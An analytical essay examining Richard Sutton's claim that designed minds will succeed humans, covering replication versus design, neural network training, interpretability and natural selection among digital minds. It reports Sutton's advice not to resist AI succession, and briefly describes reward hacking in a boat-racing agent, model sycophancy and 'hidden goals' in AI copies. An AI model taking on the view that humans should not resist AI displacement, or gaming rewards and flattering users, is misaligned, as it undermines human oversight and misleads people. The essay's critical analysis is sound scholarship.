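# The claim that design is replacing replication as the universe's next great transition

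## What Sutton claims

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that the universe is passing from an age of replication into an age of design. Since life began, he says, most interesting things have been replicators, such as plants, animals and people, which make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. He expects minds that understand how minds work to start building new ones deliberately. He thinks these new minds, or technologically augmented humans, will inevitably take over from present-day humans as the most capable and powerful beings, and he encourages people to think well of the prospect. He calls this succession, and it could happen without humans dying out. "Replacement" is a better word for the stronger outcome, in which humans are gone and AI systems remain.

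Sutton has spent his career working on AI. He won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, and co-wrote a widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that AI methods that scale with computing power eventually outperform methods that build in researchers' own knowledge. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

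In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, without being told which to take, as NUS News explained in *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), its report of a lecture Sutton gave in Singapore. The program learns a policy, which maps each situation to an action, and usually a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from a situation. The value function lets the program accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. AlphaGo, the program that beat a grandmaster at the board game Go in 2016, is the best-known product of this kind of learning.

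In *Creating Human-level AI*, the slides of a 2015 conference talk, Sutton adopted the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The definition doesn't mention brains or humans, and Sutton adds that intelligence is a matter of degree, so a machine can have more of it than a person. A machine with much more would be a superintelligence, which Fitch defines in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

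Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend or value. Sutton rejects the prevailing view that AI goals should always mirror human ones. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he told a Toronto audience in 2023 that it is arrogant to presume that human objectives are the best ones.

Sutton is mostly talking about the successors to today's chatbots. He expects these successors to learn continually from their own experience, whereas large language models learn from text that people wrote. He told his Singapore audience that the world would one day look back on large language models as a "momentary fixation".

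### The four ages

Sutton describes the ages most fully in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Richard Sutton*. In his account, dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets can give rise to life, and life, in the form of humans, is now giving rise to designed entities. He calls these the four great stages of the universe and thinks people should be proud of their part in the fourth. His count is a little loose, since stars both end the first stage and produce the second, and he gives no criterion for what makes a stage great.

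Sutton's claim depends almost entirely on the last step, from replication to design. Parents can make new intelligent beings without understanding how intelligence works, which is roughly what Sutton means by replication. The makers of a designed mind would understand it, so they could change it on purpose, "in different ways and at different speeds" than heredity allows.

Design is ancient, and Sutton counts buildings and ordinary technology among designed things. He thinks a designed thing that can itself design is new. Once AIs can do that, he suggests, they may design further AIs, and copying may drop out of the process altogether. He states the transition without qualification but presents the end of copying only as a possibility.

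### How the claim developed

Sutton contrasted replication with design on slides he showed in Puerto Rico in January 2015, before the talks that made the contrast known. One slide is a timeline of the development of life on Earth. It runs from the big bang, through the first replicators 3.7 billion years ago and the first humans a million years ago, to computers 70 years ago, with a question mark in place of dates for artificial intelligence and superintelligence. The timeline is divided into an "Age of Replicators", in which self-replicated things are the most prominent, and an "Age of Design", in which designed things are.

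Sutton's earliest recorded use of the idea dates from January 2015, eight years before the talks on succession, but it cannot be established as his first. His own list of his talks, reproduced in the Korean blog post *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*, includes a possible earlier instance from December 2013, "The AI Singularity and Prospects for Digital Immortality", but gives no abstract for it. The idea appears again in a lecture published in September 2017. According to *DeepMind's Richard Sutton* (2026), a machine-made analysis of the recording, he called it a monumental event when "things that can replicate themselves" come to understand how they work and "by design create intelligence".

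Sutton's account changed in two ways after 2015. His early timeline covered the history of life on Earth and had two named ages, but by 2025 he was describing the universe in four. The second change matters more for the argument. In one of the 2015 slides, Sutton says that human-level AI, if it is possible, is not inevitable, because humanity might destroy itself first. Otherwise, he thought, economic incentives would push towards it so hard that nobody was likely to resist or forbid it successfully, and he put the probability at about 90%. In the interview with Patel, he drops the condition about self-destruction and says the steps towards succession "seem clear and sure to happen".

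Sutton became more confident even though his timetable stayed the same. In 2015 he gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. Ten years later, in an IBM interview after the Turing Award, *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, he gave it a 25% chance within five years and a 50% chance within fifteen, again 2030 and 2040. 金 (2026) reports in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* that in July 2026 he still cited 2040 as the median estimate and said it could come ten years sooner or twenty years later.

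Sutton made the claim public in 2023, in three talks within six weeks, while people were debating a pause in AI research. The first, on 26 May, was a keynote at Upper Bound, the annual conference of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). Sutton lists it as "AI Narratives", though Amii's *Upper Bound 2023* (2023) lists it as "Insights Into Intelligence". The talk was about people's fear of AI. In its Korean summary, Sutton said that people expect a more intelligent AI to dominate or exterminate them because strong tribes have so often enslaved or slaughtered weaker ones, and they conclude that humans must control AI so that it serves only human interests. He disagreed with the conclusion and predicted a more interesting and more abundant world.

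On 21 June, at the University of Toronto's conference Absolutely Interdisciplinary, Sutton proposed that people might come to regard some AI systems, though not self-driving cars, as citizens rather than tools. He also called it inevitable that people would augment themselves with technology. According to Rifat, who wrote up the session, he suggested that AI agents might eventually assert their place as humanity's "successors". Sutton gave the idea a name on 7 July, when he titled his keynote for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai "AI Succession".

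Sutton returned to the older vocabulary in 2025. His first large public presentation after the Turing Award, again at Upper Bound, was titled *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (Amii, 2025). The "era of experience" is a phase of AI research in which systems stop learning only from human data and learn from their own interactions, while the "age of design" is a stage in the development of the universe. On 6 June he told his Singapore audience that AI is the "inevitable next step in the development of the universe". According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he used nearly the same words in Shanghai that September and added four tenets of what he called realistic prognostication. These correspond to the four-part argument for inevitability that he gave Patel the same month.

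There is less material from 2026. In February Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, again presented AI as the universe's next big step. His later lectures that year were about engineering. At MIT in May and in Shanghai in July he described OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), a plan for an agent that sets its own sub-problems and learns from solving them. Neither The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) nor 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, mentions succession. The MIT lecture is still relevant to the claim because Sutton thought it possible that the core of such a mind would fit into something like five pages of code, which suggests that he expects its makers to understand it thoroughly. He also said that researchers don't have it yet, so by his own account the age of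 design has not yet produced the kind of mind that is supposed to define it.

### Four theses in one sentence

The abstract of the February 2026 talk packs most of the position into a single sentence. One can see AI, writes Sutton, in *The future of AI*, as the universe's "inevitable next big step", "in which case" people should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. That sentence, and most of the talks, run together claims of quite different kinds:

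1. A description: a new age is beginning, in which designed things become more prominent than replicated ones.
2. A prediction: AI or augmented humans will inevitably succeed present-day humans.
3. A valuation: this is good.
4. Advice: people should not resist succession, and should plan for it.

Sutton moves from the first two claims to the fourth with the words "in which case." He doesn't state the third, but he must be assuming it, since nobody would embrace something with pride merely because it was coming. The four claims depend surprisingly little on one another.

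Someone could accept the whole description and still reject the prediction. The 2015 slide defines an age by what is most prominent in it, which need not be what holds power. Cities are already full of designed things, and humans run them. A person could agree that people will soon design minds too and still expect humans to stay in charge of those minds.

The prediction of succession also does not depend on the description of the four ages, so the argument for it would be no stronger or weaker if that description turned out to be bad cosmology. Sutton's argument to Patel was, in brief, that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will come to understand how intelligence works, that they will go on to reach superintelligence, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. Only the second step, about understanding intelligence, overlaps with the description,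 and none of the steps involves dust, stars or replicators.

Patel accepted Sutton's prediction without accepting that the outcome would be good. He told Sutton that he agreed with all four steps and with what follows from them, then spent much of the remaining conversation pressing him on what kind of successors they would be. Sutton had left room for the question by saying that succession could have "good outcomes as well as less good outcomes, bad outcomes". This seems to conflict with his remarks in Singapore three months earlier, when, according to NUS News, he called the outcome of AI development an "unalloyed good". Perhaps he was describing the general direction in Singapore and particular futures with Patel. Either way, a prediction that allows for both good and bad outcomes isn't a reason to think the outcome will be good.

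The valuation doesn't depend on a prediction, either. A person can think a world of greater minds would be good and still doubt that anyone will ever reach it. In slides from 2015, Sutton already called AI a great scientific prize while giving it a 10% chance of never arriving.

The advice not to resist succession is the easiest of the four to separate from the others. If succession is inevitable, resistance will eventually fail, but delaying succession or steering it towards one kind of successor rather than another may still be worth a great deal. If succession is good but not inevitable, "do not resist" is too weak, and the advice should be to help it along. Someone who dreads succession could also accept the advice, for a reason Sutton gives in his 2015 slides. He argues that slavery is wrong and also fails in the long run, so people who make superintelligent slaves will end up with superintelligent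 adversaries, and humans had better share power.

The second thesis is in some tension with the fourth. If nothing can prevent succession, urging people not to resist can only affect how it happens and how they feel about it, not whether it happens. Sutton seems to see this, since he tells Patel that "our choice" is whether to regard the AIs as offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and be horrified. He also says that he wants change to be voluntary rather than imposed. His four steps don't guarantee that, so a succession forced on unwilling people would fulfil his prediction but go against his advice.

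### What "succession" can mean

The word covers at least three futures: humans might no longer be the most capable beings, they might no longer steer events, or they might no longer exist. The first could happen without the second, and the second without the third. People of ordinary ability often govern people cleverer than themselves, so humans could stop being the most intelligent beings and still keep control. Many animals survive without steering events. Someone who agrees to the first future could therefore fairly object on learning that the speaker meant the third.

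In January 2015 Sutton fully endorsed the first meaning, saying that AI would bring beings "inevitably much more powerful than our current selves". He partly endorsed the second. He wrote that the AIs "will not all be under our control" and that "conventional humans will be less important", but this was on a slide about sharing power, where he called for social, legal and political mechanisms to make the sharing work. Humans would lose sole control but keep some of it, and they would certainly still exist.

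Sutton went further in another talk that year. He supposed that "everything fails" and AI kills everybody, then asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not "the final form of intelligent life in the universe". The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the talk in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, published in his newsletter Obsolete, but doesn't identify it, and the words are not on the January slides. This is undoubtedly the third meaning, but Sutton was asking how to value a hypothetical extinction, not forecasting one.

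The three talks of 2023 differ in the same way. In May, Sutton treated the first meaning mainly as the premise of other people's fears, and he rejected the story of conquest that they build on it. In June he spoke of successors but also envisaged AI agents living peacefully alongside humans, and Rifat describes the discussion as being about a future in which the two might coexist as equals. Equals would share control, so this is again the first meaning with part of the second. His strongest language came in July, the month of the Shanghai keynote. Obsolete quotes him as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The word "could" leaves the third meaning as a possibility, but his advice not to resist now covers it. The risk of human extinction is therefore not, for Sutton, a sufficient reason to resist succession.

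Sutton confirmed this when Lovely asked him. "Biological extinction, that's not the point," he says in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), and adds that humanity's understanding, intelligence and consciousness can continue "without meat humans". He still isn't predicting that humans will vanish, but he doesn't rank the distinction between succession and replacement among the most important things, though most people would rank it first.

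By 2025 Sutton's wording is milder, but he commits more firmly to the second meaning. In the Singapore lecture, as reported, he speaks of superintelligent agents and peaceful coexistence, which supports only the first meaning. He does tell Patel, however, that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time, which is a claim about who directs events. He does not say that they will gain all the resources and power, or that humans will die. The February 2026 abstract does not commit him to any particular one of the three meanings, since a "next big step" is compatible with all of them.

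Two features of Sutton's position blur the scheme. He doubts that humans steer events now. He tells Patel that most of humanity has no influence over who controls the atom bombs or the nation states, and an August 2024 interview, The Trajectory's *Richard Sutton* (2024), is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". For somebody who believes this, the second meaning describes a smaller loss than it does for somebody who thinks governments and voters are in charge, however badly. Sutton also attaches the phrase "or augmented humans" to the prediction. If the successors are people who have rebuilt themselves, "humans no longer exist" could be true of conventional humans but false of their descendants, and the change need not have killed anyone.

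## What separates a designed thing from a replicated one

Sutton's description of a new age rests on a contrast between replicated things and designed things. The word "replicator" comes from biology, where its meaning is narrower than Sutton's. Richard Dawkins introduced it in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) because he wanted a more general term than "gene". In 1982, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), he defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". He said replicators last a long time and produce many accurate copies. A gene lasts as a sequence rather than as a physical object. It loses half its substance every time its cell divides, but copies of the sequence keep appearing in descendants.

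The philosopher Kim Sterelny and two colleagues require copies of copies, each able to produce the next, so one batch of similar things isn't enough. A factory may turn out a thousand identical chairs from one drawing, but the chairs don't produce one another. If somebody scratches a chair, the next one off the line won't have the scratch. Sterelny and his colleagues do count some things that don't pass through DNA, such as a burrow that successive generations of animals use or a song that a bird learns, so a replicator needn't be alive. None of these definitions includes whether anybody understands the thing, which is what Sutton cares about most.

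Sutton gives people, animals and plants as examples of replicators, but they don't meet Dawkins's standard. Sexual reproduction breaks up and recombines the parents' genetic material. Organisms also mostly can't pass on changes to their bodies, so a carpenter who loses a finger still has children with ten fingers. Dawkins called the organism a "vehicle" for its genes. The philosopher David Hull preferred "interactor", meaning something that interacts as a whole with its environment in a way that causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. In a population of rabbits, the rabbits are the interactors and their genes are the replicators.

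I don't think anyone should hold this against Sutton for long, except that the terms matter later.

Natural selection can work without replicators. On an older account, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith defends, it needs only individuals that vary, variants that differ in fitness, and offspring that tend to resemble their parents. Large rabbits might have larger young than average, and selection could then increase the rabbits' average size over time, though no rabbit was a copy of another. Sutton could therefore replace "replicators" with "reproducers" without changing his timeline.

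### Von Neumann's machine

A harder problem for the contrast is that somebody can design a replicator. In the 1940s, before anyone knew the structure of DNA, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. A machine that builds from a description needs a description of itself. If that description has to include itself, it must also include a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann escaped the regress, as the book chapter *From Idea to Reality* explains, by using one description in two ways:

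1. A constructor reads the description as instructions and builds a new machine, which has no description yet.
2. A copier duplicates the description without interpreting it.
3. The parent gives the duplicate to the new machine, which can then repeat the process.

Living cells do much the same. They read DNA to make proteins and, in a separate process, copy it for their daughter cells. In both cases, offspring inherit errors in the description and pass them on, so the line can evolve. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, illustrates this with an extra part that plays no role in copying. If the description of that part mutates, the next machine has a different part but can still reproduce.

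A thing can be both replicated and designed. Von Neumann's machine is a replicator by any of the biologists' definitions, and von Neumann knew what every component was for. The first full implementation, in 1995, needed about 63 billion steps to copy itself, and its authors had not yet seen it finish when they published it. But nobody would say that they, or von Neumann, didn't understand how it worked.

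### Three questions in one definition

Sutton avoids this difficulty by defining replication differently. "Replicated means you can make copies of them, but you don't really understand them," he told Patel. He says people understand how a designed intelligence works and can therefore change it. By this definition, von Neumann's machine is designed, even though it copies itself.

The definition combines three questions that can have different answers: whether new variants arise by chance or by somebody's choice, whether the maker copies an existing thing or builds each one from a plan, and whether the maker understands it. Sutton's replicated things vary by chance, multiply by copying and have makers who don't understand them. His designed things differ on all three counts, though many real things fall somewhere between the two.

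| Thing | Where new variants come from | How it multiplies | Whether its maker understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Random mutation, followed by natural selection | It copies its DNA and divides | No; the parent cell understands nothing |
| Bred dog | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes, followed by a breeder's choice | Sexual reproduction | Breeders know which traits run in families, but little about how genes produce them |
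| Gene-edited child | An editor's choice in a few places, chance elsewhere | Sexual reproduction | In part, for the edited genes; hardly at all for the rest |
| Building | An architect's choice | Builders construct each one from a plan | Mostly |
| Copied program | Programmers' choices, including their mistakes | A computer copies the file | Its programmers mostly do; the person copying it may not |
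| Trained neural network | Engineers choose the method and data; training sets the contents | A computer copies the file | Engineers understand the method well and the contents only in part |

Only the bacterium and the building fit the contrast neatly. Dog breeders deliberately changed animals for centuries by choosing which ones mated, with hardly any understanding of heredity. Understanding may make deliberate change faster and more precise, but it isn't required. It also isn't always enough, since astronomers know a fair amount about how stars burn but can't alter one.

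Sutton counts augmented humans among the possible successors, so the gene-edited child matters to his prediction. Such a child would inherit most of their genome, with only a few parts designed. No obvious number of edits would move a person from the age of replicators into the age of design, so if design is a matter of degree, the transition presumably is too.

A copied program is a far better replicator, in the biological sense, than a human being. The copies are usually exact, anyone can copy them again, and a bug in the original appears in all of them. Sutton can still call the program designed, because its programmers understand it. But then the "you" in his definition has to mean someone who understands the program, not whoever copies it.

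Sutton himself expects digital minds to multiply by copying. He told Patel that every child has to learn about the world anew, whereas a digital intelligence could learn once and its makers could copy what it learned into the next one. He repeated the point in 2026 in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview with him and his Oak Lab co-founder. He said future robots won't all learn from scratch: "we'll just copy the agent and keep learning from there."

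This seems to conflict with Sutton's suggestion to Patel that future AIs "may not be replicated at all". The two remarks are consistent if "replicated" means "copied without understanding". In that case, the robot is a replicated thing by Sutton's own definition if nobody understands what it has learned before copying it.

### How training sets the weights

A neural network is a very large piece of arithmetic. It has layers of simple units with connections between them, and each connection has a number, its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule to the total and passes it on. Different weights turn the same input into different outputs, so what the network has learned is in its weights. A language model acquires them roughly as follows:

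1. Engineers choose the arrangement of layers, the training text and a measure of error. They start the weights at random values.
2. The network receives some text, say "The capital of France is", and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.
3. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that really comes next. The usual measure of error is *L* = −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the right token. If it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.61. At 0.8 it would be about 0.22.
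4. A procedure called backpropagation works back through the layers and calculates, for every weight *w*, how quickly the error would change if that weight rose slightly. This is the slope ∂*L*/∂*w*.
5. The program moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error: new *w* = *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is the step size. With a slope of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.005.
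6. The program repeats this with more text, a huge number of times. Developers then usually train the network further, for example on people's judgements of its answers, and freeze the weights before releasing it.

Engineers write the rule that produces the 0.005, but nobody chooses the number itself. Engineers could check the arithmetic for any single weight without learning what that weight contributes to the network's behaviour, because a weight may matter only in combination with many others.

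This is why many researchers describe such systems as grown. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference in Berkeley that the technology is "more akin to something grown than something made". In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) says that developers set up the right initial conditions and get something too complex for them to have designed themselves.

The comparison with growing a plant fits the contents of a network, but it understates what engineers decide. A tomato seed already holds instructions that natural selection shaped over a very long time, whereas a new network holds random numbers. Engineers choose everything that turns those numbers into something useful, including the data, the error measure and the later rounds of training. They can also throw the result away and start again with different choices. Engineers therefore seem to design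 the training process, but not most of what the trained network contains.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton has long urged AI researchers to build minds in roughly this way. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew on four fields in which researchers had tried to put their own knowledge into machines and lost to people who relied on computing power:

- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 used massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game.
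- In Go, the same thing happened about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods did better in a 1970s competition than methods built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.
- In computer vision, researchers once had programs look for edges and cylinders, and later dropped this for neural networks that learned what to look for.

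The essay's lesson about computing power is well known, but its other lesson bears more directly on design. Sutton writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. He argues that they should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity, and leave the search for good approximations to those methods.

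The bitter lesson is hard to reconcile with an age in which minds are special because their makers understand them. A researcher who follows it will decide as little as possible about what the finished mind contains, so the better the advice works, the less of the mind anyone will have designed.

In the 2015 slides that introduced the Age of Design, Sutton had already distinguished two ways to create AI. "Design" means using intuitions about how human intelligence works to engineer something similar. "Meta-design" means designing only general principles and algorithms, and letting computation and data determine the rest. He says that design has always been more appealing in the short run and meta-design more successful in the long run, so in the talk's terms, the age takes its name from the approach he expects to be less successful.

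His later language is even closer to Clark's. The Tech reported that at MIT in May 2026 he described a mind that "contains nothing specific to the world" and predicted that textbooks would one day tell people to "grow knowledge, complexity, and conceptual structures".

Sutton could answer that the bitter lesson is temporary. When Patel asked whether millions of AI researchers might one day make hand-crafted solutions worthwhile, Sutton said the lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and needn't hold for the next 70. Perhaps later designers could write a mind's contents directly. But he gave no reason to expect this, and earlier in the same exchange he had argued the other way. He said that AlphaZero, the game-playing program that followed AlphaGo, improved on it by doing without human knowledge, and he asked why anyone would use another agent's expertise to teach a system that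 learns so well from experience.

### Understanding the learner

Sutton has a better reply, in two parts. He doesn't regard today's language models as the minds he means. He told Patel that they are "so uncontrolled, so unknown" that they are a poor way to do science, because researchers have fed them so much that no one really knows what information they had beforehand. In the Sequoia interview he called them an amazing scientific breakthrough but put fluent language at about 20% or a quarter of intelligence. If they aren't the final form, people's failure to understand them is little evidence about whether people will understand the final form.

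This part of Sutton's reply does little to help his case, because there is no reason to think the systems he wants to build would be easier to interpret. They would keep learning after release, so their weights would drift away from anything their makers had tested. They would also invent their own concepts. Sutton told Sequoia that no one can say in advance what the right abstractions are, because they depend on the agent's world. Javed compared these abstractions to the private vocabulary of elite athletes, who have odd names for some of the very specific things they do and no names for others. An engineer who examined such an agent after a few years would be looking for concepts that nobody had chosen and that might not have names.

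The other part of the reply is much stronger. Understanding a mind could mean understanding the principles by which it learns, not knowing everything it has learned. The 2015 slides define the creation of human-level AI as the point when people understand "the principles of intelligence" well enough to create beings as intelligent as themselves, and compare this with Darwin's discovery of evolution. Darwin understood something important about where beetles come from without being able to list them all. If the core of a mind does fit into five pages of code, as Sutton thinks it may, then someone who understands those pages knows, in an ordinary sense, how the mind works.

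Sutton almost has to mean this, given his view of complexity. He and Javed hold the "big world hypothesis", which says that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. Javed concluded that two equally large systems can't model each other. If he is right, people could never fully grasp the contents of a mind as complex as their own, let alone a superintelligent one, so an age of design that required them to do so would never arrive.

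So "grown, not designed" doesn't refute Sutton, but his reply weakens the inference from understanding to control. Someone who understands a learning algorithm can change how fast it learns, what it gets rewarded for and how much it remembers, which is more than any parent can do. But that person may not be able to find and remove a single false belief or unwanted goal in the finished mind.

Clark recalls an example from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei were both at OpenAI. They wrote about a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. Its reward was the score, and it discovered that it could score by driving through the same barrel over and over, hitting walls and catching fire, without ever finishing the race. Its makers had picked both the learning method and the reward, but the behaviour still surprised them. Sutton could fairly say that they were also in a good position to work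 out what had gone wrong and choose a different reward. They had the kind of understanding his definition calls for, and it helped them fix the behaviour more than it helped them predict it.

### What developers know about their systems

Current systems offer similar evidence. Clark said in October 2025 that developers were growing "extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand". They test each larger one to find out what it can do, whereas an architect usually knows a building's main features before it is built. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, its new model at the time, it found stronger signs of what researchers call situational awareness. The model sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool. Clark described this as a symptom of something inside the system that its developers could not fully explain or predict.

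Clark has a stake in people taking AI seriously, and his speech is full of mysterious creatures, so his choice of images isn't neutral. Still, a founder's admission that his company doesn't fully understand its own product is more credible than a boast would be.

Developers also get traits they probably didn't want. Clark's newsletter summarises a study in which researchers from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon tested 11 leading models for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality. If developers train models on people's approval, they may well reward flattery unintentionally.

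Interpretability researchers are trying to close the gap by studying networks from the inside. They look for patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, then alter those patterns to see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. When this works, it is very close to what Sutton means by design, because the researchers use their understanding of a mechanism to change it deliberately. But explaining part of a network is much easier than explaining the whole, and being able to control one pattern doesn't mean knowing how the rest of the network will respond.

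A builder expects to replace a door without damaging the roof, but small changes to a neural network are hard to contain. Javed told Sequoia that updating a whole model on a single new example damages what the model had already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. He gave the example of Cursor, a coding tool whose makers avoid the problem by collecting data from many users and making one update from the whole batch. That works for general improvements, but not for teaching one copy of the model one particular thing.

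Sutton thinks the problem is "totally curable". In the first part of his cure, the system learns a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. The second part is an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps adding new units with random weights while ordinary training tests them. He calls this "generate and test". It would make a mind easier to change, though not necessarily easier to understand. It also resembles the older way of producing novelty, which is random variation and selection. The human immune system does something comparable when it mutates the genes of its B-cells at a very high rate and multiplies the cells that recognise an invader. Sutton would be designing a mind that makes some of its own discoveries this way.

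He says researchers work like this too. He told Patel that nothing in the standard training method makes a network generalise well, that is, handle new cases sensibly after learning from old ones. When networks do generalise well, he said, it is because people have tried different things and settled on one that worked. A lot of engineering is done this way, but it is closer to dog breeding than to building from a theory.

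### AIs that design AIs

Sutton thinks the really new thing is a designed mind that can design others. In 2025, Clark thought an early form of this had begun. He said that AI had been useless for developing AI a few years before, and had then made programmers slightly faster. By the time he spoke, AI systems were contributing substantial pieces of code to the tools and training systems for their successors. He called this "AI that improves bits of the next AI" and said it wasn't yet self-improving AI.

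AI systems could take over far more of this work without understanding the networks they produce. Like the human engineers it works with, an AI can write better training code without knowing what the resulting network will contain. To satisfy Sutton's definition, AIs would have to understand the minds they make.

According to NUS News, Sutton said in his Singapore lecture that superintelligent agents would take several decades to develop, and longer if they were to design and replicate things without prompting.

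Sutton also doubts that such minds could easily understand one another. He described to Patel an AI that sends a copy of itself to learn something new and then tries to merge the results into its own mind. He said this would be dangerous because the new material could contain viruses or "hidden goals" that would change the AI or even destroy it. The danger exists only if the AI can't tell by inspection what its copy has learned, so Sutton seems to expect that minds in the age of design will remain partly opaque, even to the minds that made them.

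## Whether designed minds escape natural selection

Sutton told Patel that one day "everything will be done by design and construction rather than by replication". Natural selection works by some things leaving more copies than others, and it requires so little that it could continue even if nobody copied minds any more.

The evolutionary geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave the best-known version of the account that does without replicators. He reduced Darwin's theory to three principles:

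1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

A population will evolve as long as all three principles hold. None of them requires genes, and Lewontin points out that cultural inheritance would work as well as biological inheritance. Resources don't have to be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Lewontin restated the principles in 1985 and called them "necessary as well as sufficient" (quoted by Godfrey-Smith in *Evolution and Natural Selection*). Theorists still argue over the details, mostly how to treat pure chance, but *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes the principles as generally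 accepted.

Lewontin's best example of natural selection outside living things is a test-tube experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, who mixed RNA with its chemical ingredients and an enzyme that copies it. When they added a substance that interferes with copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the mutant would grow from 1% of the RNA to half in about 26 minutes. Without the substance, both kinds doubled every minute, so the mutant's share would have stayed at 1%.

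The principles don't exclude design either. They require individuals to differ, but the differences can have any origin, whether a mutation or an engineer's decision. A breeder who lets only calm dogs mate satisfies all three principles.

### Spawning and building

Digital minds should easily meet the conditions for natural selection, since a computer can copy one exactly and with little effort. Sutton asked Patel what an AI should do when it gets more computing power. It could make itself more capable, or "spawn off a copy" of itself to study a distant place or new subject and report back. Sutton said he wasn't sure of the answer.

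Selection might determine whether AIs mostly enlarge themselves or make copies, whatever anyone concludes about the question. Suppose some AIs usually use new computing power to enlarge themselves, others usually use it to make copies, and each copy inherits its parent's habit. The copiers will then become more common, even if no AI wants that, unless the larger minds gain so much extra computing power that they end up making more copies.

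Selection could also act on pieces of minds, such as the hidden goals that Sutton fears a returning copy might bring back. Lewontin describes a similar case in the fungus *Aspergillus*, where a mutant particle in the cells out-copies the normal version, but a fungus with only the mutant kind dies. Selection among particles therefore favours the mutant, while selection among whole fungi opposes it. A fragment of code could likewise spread through many minds while harming them, and minds that checked what they read would do better than those that didn't.

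Sutton's forecast goes further than spawning, because he thinks copying itself may stop. Even if AIs built every successor from a fresh plan, Lewontin's third principle could still hold, because it requires only a correlation between parent and offspring. If AIs that design many successors tend to design prolific successors, their kind will spread. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that even developers who train a system from scratch today reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments, so each generation resembles the last.

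Designers could break the correlation between their own tendency to build new minds and that of the minds they build. This would be an odd policy for a designer with goals, who would normally want successors that carry on the work.

### The 99-month example

The arithmetic shows how little selection needs. Suppose there are two designs of digital mind, A and B. Every month, A multiplies its copies by 1.10 and B by 1.05. All copies are exact, none ever dies, and B starts with 99% of the population. After *t* months, the ratio of A's copies to B's is

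(1/99) × (1.10/1.05)^*t*.

The ratio reaches 1 when *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 98.8, so A passes half of the population after about 99 months, or a little over eight years. Its share is about 10% after 52 months and about 90% after 146.

If the population began with 99 copies of B and one of A, there would be about 12,400 copies of B and 12,500 of A after 99 months. A would have overtaken B without anyone attacking B, and someone who counted only copies of B would see steady growth.

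Now suppose a common rule makes both designs multiply by 1.05. The ratio stays at 1 to 99 forever. It would also stay there if the rule set the factor at 1.50 or forbade copying altogether.

A short formula covers both cases. If *p* is A's share, *a* and *b* are the monthly multipliers of A and B, and *w* is the average multiplier for the whole population, then A's share changes in one month by

Δ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*)/*w*.

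This is a simple case of the Price equation, which Hendrycks relies on because it doesn't refer to genetics. A's share grows by only about 0.05 of a percentage point in the first month, but by about 1.2 points a month when the two designs have equal shares. The shares don't change if the multipliers are equal or if only one design exists (*p* is 0 or 1).

Design therefore ends selection only if something holds copying rates equal or stops variation. A designer might do either, but designing the minds does not guarantee it. A designer could also let selection continue and repeatedly reverse its effects. In the example, developers could stop A's share from growing by rebuilding about one in every 22 copies of A as B each month. They would have to continue for as long as A kept its advantage.

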